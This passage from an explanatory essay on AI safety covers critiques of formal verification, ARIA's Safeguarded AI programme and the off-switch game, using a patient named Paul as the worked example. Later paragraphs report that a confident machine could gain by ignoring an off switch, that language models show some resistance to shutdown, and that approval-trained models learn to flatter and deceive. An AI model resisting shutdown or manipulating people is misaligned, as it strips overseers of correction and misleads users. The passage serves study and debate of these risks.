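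Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent that effort working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that we have no proof that DNA synthesis machines can't be used to make smallpox or that drones can't crash. Such proofs would be very valuable, so he thinks we would already have some if they were remotely practical.

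In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author of the proposal recalls that three leading computer scientists argued against formal methods in 1979, and says this set the field back by decades. If so, the lack of proofs may partly reflect a lack of effort. But that history concerns proofs about programs. Dickson's examples also need an accurate model of biology or the weather, which more work on proofs wouldn't provide.

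The British government's research agency ARIA is backing a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched, with £59 million. The programme originally aimed to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI systems. By 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it had changed direction to focus more sharply on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, with Dalrymple moving to technical advisor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* describes the tools as meant to let large numbers of AI agents produce verified work much faster than people can.

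ARIA says it changed course because AI had advanced so quickly, not because harm was too hard to define. But the new focus also avoids some of that difficulty. People can't easily say exactly what would count as harming Paul, but they can often say exactly what a piece of software should do, such as never reveal a password. AI agents can then do much of the work of proving that the software meets that requirement.

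### Machines that are unsure what people want

A machine that knows its description of human values is incomplete has a reason to consult people. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this reasoning with a machine that a person can switch off. Suppose a machine could move Paul to a quieter ward. The move is worth 10 if he would like it and −20 if he wouldn't, and not moving him is worth 0. A machine that asks first moves him only if he says yes.

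| Machine's confidence that Paul would like the move | Move him without asking | Ask, if Paul always knows what he wants | Ask, if Paul gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If Paul always knows what he wants, asking him is never worse than moving him without asking, and it is better whenever the machine is at all uncertain. Likewise, the machine has reason to let people switch it off, since they would do so only if it was about to make a mistake.

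This approach also suits values that change. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) argues that a fixed objective can go out of date, for example when people come to care more about the environment. A machine that keeps asking people what they value can detect such changes. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, similarly defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines.

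But the last column of the table shows that if Paul sometimes answers wrongly, a machine that is 95% confident does slightly better, by its own estimate, if it doesn't ask him. The machine would have the same reason to ignore an off switch if it thought people might press the switch by mistake. Engineers could require it to ask anyway, but then its safety would depend on that requirement rather than on its uncertainty. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being switched off, though he says it's unclear how much of this is role-play.

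The machine's confidence may also be misplaced. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that Paul wants quiet or that he wants company. But Paul wants to stay by the window because he can see his street from there. If he says no to the quieter ward, the machine becomes more confident that he wants company, and might move him to a busier ward without asking. Engineers can add "something else" as a third possibility, but the machine can't work out what Paul would prefer in that case.

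Asking people what they want can also change their answer. Neth notes that language models trained on users' approval can learn to flatter and deceive because users like it. Edelman and colleagues argue that a bare list of preferences can't show whether someone would endorse a change of mind on reflection or whether it came from pressure or manipulation. If Paul starts saying that he prefers talking to the machine to seeing Ruth, the machine needs some way to tell whether he has discovered what he wants or been talked into it, and he might not know himself if it asked.
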